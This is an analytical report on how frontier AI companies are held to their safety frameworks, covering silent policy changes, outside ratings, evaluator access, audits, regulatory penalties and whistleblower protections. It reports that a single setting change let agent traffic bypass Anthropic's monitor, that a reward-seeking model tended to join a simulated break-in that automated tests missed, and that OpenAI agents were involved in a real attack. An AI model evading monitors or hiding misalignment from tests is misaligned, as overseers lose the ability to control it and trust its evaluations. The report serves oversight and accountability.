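Suppose a company makes 20 material changes. Its announcement clearly identifies seven, mentions the general subject of another seven without saying what changed, and omits six. Under Zhu's strict standard, the last two groups are both silent changes, which makes 13 of the 20, or 65 per cent. Under his lenient standard, only the six omitted changes are silent, or 30 per cent. His actual results were 64 and 30 per cent.

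Three-quarters of the changes he traced weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, companies made 70 per cent of the weakenings silently, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

AI models did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows. Repeated runs gave largely the same results, but similar models can make the same mistakes, and no second person coded the changes independently. The exact percentages should therefore be read with some caution.

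California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list every commitment it changed. Zhu wants the law to require such a list. Anthropic already comes close, because it has published a marked-up copy with each revision of its policy since version 2.2. A list would take almost no effort to produce, and without one an auditor might not notice that the developer had dropped a commitment.

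### Do good marks mean good practice?

A rating of a company's written framework is weak evidence of what the company does in practice. Suppose one company promises ten safeguards and runs four, while another promises five and runs all five. The first would probably get the higher score for its framework, even though the second runs more safeguards.

According to SaferAI, xAI tied for the top score on commitments to publish risk assessments, at 75 per cent, but had released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results. xAI had promised to share those results.

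The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the companies' frameworks. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material, test results and a company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

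The index partly measures agreement with the institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. The index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers should know about his opinion, though it doesn't invalidate the experts' grades.

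SaferAI put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework was more explicit about scenarios and monitoring after release, but the index placed Google DeepMind clearly ahead. Both ratings could be right, since SaferAI rated only the text of the frameworks and the index covered a much wider range of evidence.

Neither could establish whether a company follows its framework internally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited, partly because little information was public and no standardised external audits existed.

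### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a role before and after release. Under its Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

For monitoring after release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. This access lets them tell a model that can't help with a weapon from one that refuses to.

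The signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against them for their tests or publications if they act responsibly, for example by not disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. It can normally delay their publications by at most 30 business days.

These protections are useful, especially the limit on delay. But an evaluator who can only query a model learns little about the company. They can't see whether staff ignore alarms or whether the monitors miss some of the agents working inside the company.

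### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators get much of the access that a company's own staff have, usually while working at its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this access lets evaluators examine live systems and follow up on unexpected findings.

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 supports that argument. METR found that one monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. Neither a public test score nor Anthropic's policy would have revealed this.

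METR and Redwood Research had narrower access when they investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whether or not competitors did the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

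Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR's access as the highest of three levels at Anthropic:

| Level | What evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, which includes the biosecurity group SecureBio | What they need for a narrow review | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Middle | More information | Findings, without prior approval |
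| Highest, so far only METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Findings, without prior approval; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |

Anthropic chooses the evaluators, though it says they must be financially and operationally independent. Their freedom to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Anthropic could block an unfavourable report at the lowest level of this freedom but not at the highest, where METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

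Redactions can keep readers from checking METR's conclusions, as they did with its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could still publish its own estimate, which is far better than having the estimate vetoed.

The small number of researchers is another limitation. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He noted that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people each reading 50 items a day would need 233 working days to read 70,000, roughly the number of messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged before and during the Hugging Face attack.

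Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but they don't have to if they choose what to examine. Suppose a monitor fails on 5 per cent of days. An evaluator who checks 20 random days has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, and one who checks 59 has a 95 per cent chance. This works only if the evaluators pick the days, because even a large sample may prove nothing if the company picks them.

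Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Eventually, evaluators would also turn to the government if that failed. These steps would help because an embedded evaluator can publish a warning but cannot make a company stop.

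### Audits in Illinois, California and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than voluntary access with SB 315, which requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The audits begin in 2028, according to a summary of an article by Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The developer chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Company audits ordinarily work this way, but the arrangement gives an auditor who wants to keep a client a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning auditors from an approved list and funding them through a levy on developers.

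AI systems can also change a lot between annual audits. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Annual audits are better suited to checking procedures that change slowly, such as who reviews alarms and whether the company keeps its logs.

California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit, but the state has since adopted standards for independent AI auditors. Such standards can keep unqualified firms out, but even a qualified auditor will be ineffective if the developer shows it only finished reports. A developer may report that a monitor covers all agents, for example, and the auditor would need the logs to find out that it doesn't.

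The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored a bad audit would break a public promise but no law. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none had passed by late November.

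All these arrangements need independent experts, who are scarce and tend to change employers. Three contributors who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's guide to California's law have since moved, one to the state office that receives incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts, though mainly to protect the companies' secrets.

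### What a regulator can do after a bad finding

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing to give information or giving misleading information.

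For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum penalty is 600 million euros. California's SB 53 allows up to one million dollars per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. The two limits may be closer than they look if a company commits many violations, but SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a single violation. If a developer skips a weekly check for a year, a court might count one violation or 52, so the maximum penalty could be 1 million or 52 million dollars.

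California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is unlikely to settle this, because it doesn't rely on SB 53's reporting rules.

SB 53 creates a way to enforce company promises. A large developer must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. If a developer claims to monitor all its internal agents but monitors only half, the attorney general could have two grounds for a case. Neither ground applies if the developer says it monitors half and does so.

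### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a developer has broken a promise long before an auditor does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Such violations include a developer's failure to follow its framework or report a critical safety incident.

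If the company has broken no rule, SB 53 protects a warning about catastrophic risk only if it comes from the limited group of staff who deal with critical safety incidents. The law therefore protects many more people when they report a broken rule than when they warn that the rules are too weak.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must give the employee who made a report monthly updates and brief the board every quarter on reports and the company's response. LawAI warns that employees may use the channel in good faith but are protected from retaliation only if they meet the stricter standard of "reasonable cause". Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

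The fine for retaliating against an employee over a report is at most 10,000 dollars per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. It is unlikely to deter a company with revenue of over 500 million dollars. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

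SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, although they may see the same problems as staff. The EU Code's promise of no retaliation does cover them, but only if they evaluate companies that signed the Code.

### Auditing a company against its own rules

One objection to audits is that they can certify that a company followed rules it wrote and can change. The objection is strongest when a company changes a rule before the rule would start to constrain it.

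Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having defined ASL-4 in the detail it had first promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. An auditor would have found a breach on this point under the 2023 policy but not under the policy in force at the release. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but left it out of its main list of changes.

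The terms of an audit may also exclude the results that matter. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored provided for outside compliance reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic ran an alignment test without checking whether the test worked.

That omission can be serious. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment. A compliance audit could have approved those tests because the company ran them, while an evaluator with access to the model might have discovered that they missed the problem.

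Compliance audits are still worth having. Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months without the biological-weapons filters. An auditor could have found this by checking whether the filters were running, without judging whether the policy was wise. The law also sets some of the rules. EU signatories can't leave loss of control out of their frameworks, and an Illinois auditor also checks compliance with the statute.

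Auditors would be more useful if they had to compare each framework with its previous version and report every commitment the company had weakened. A company could still lower its standards, but it would be harder to do so unnoticed.

Auditing whether the rules keep risk acceptable is much harder, because nobody has agreed on how much risk is acceptable and auditors have no better tests than the companies do. METR and Anthropic studied much of the same evidence and still disagreed about whether the company's models might have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor who had to answer yes or no would have been guessing. It would be more honest to publish the range of plausible answers and let a regulator decide how much caution to require.
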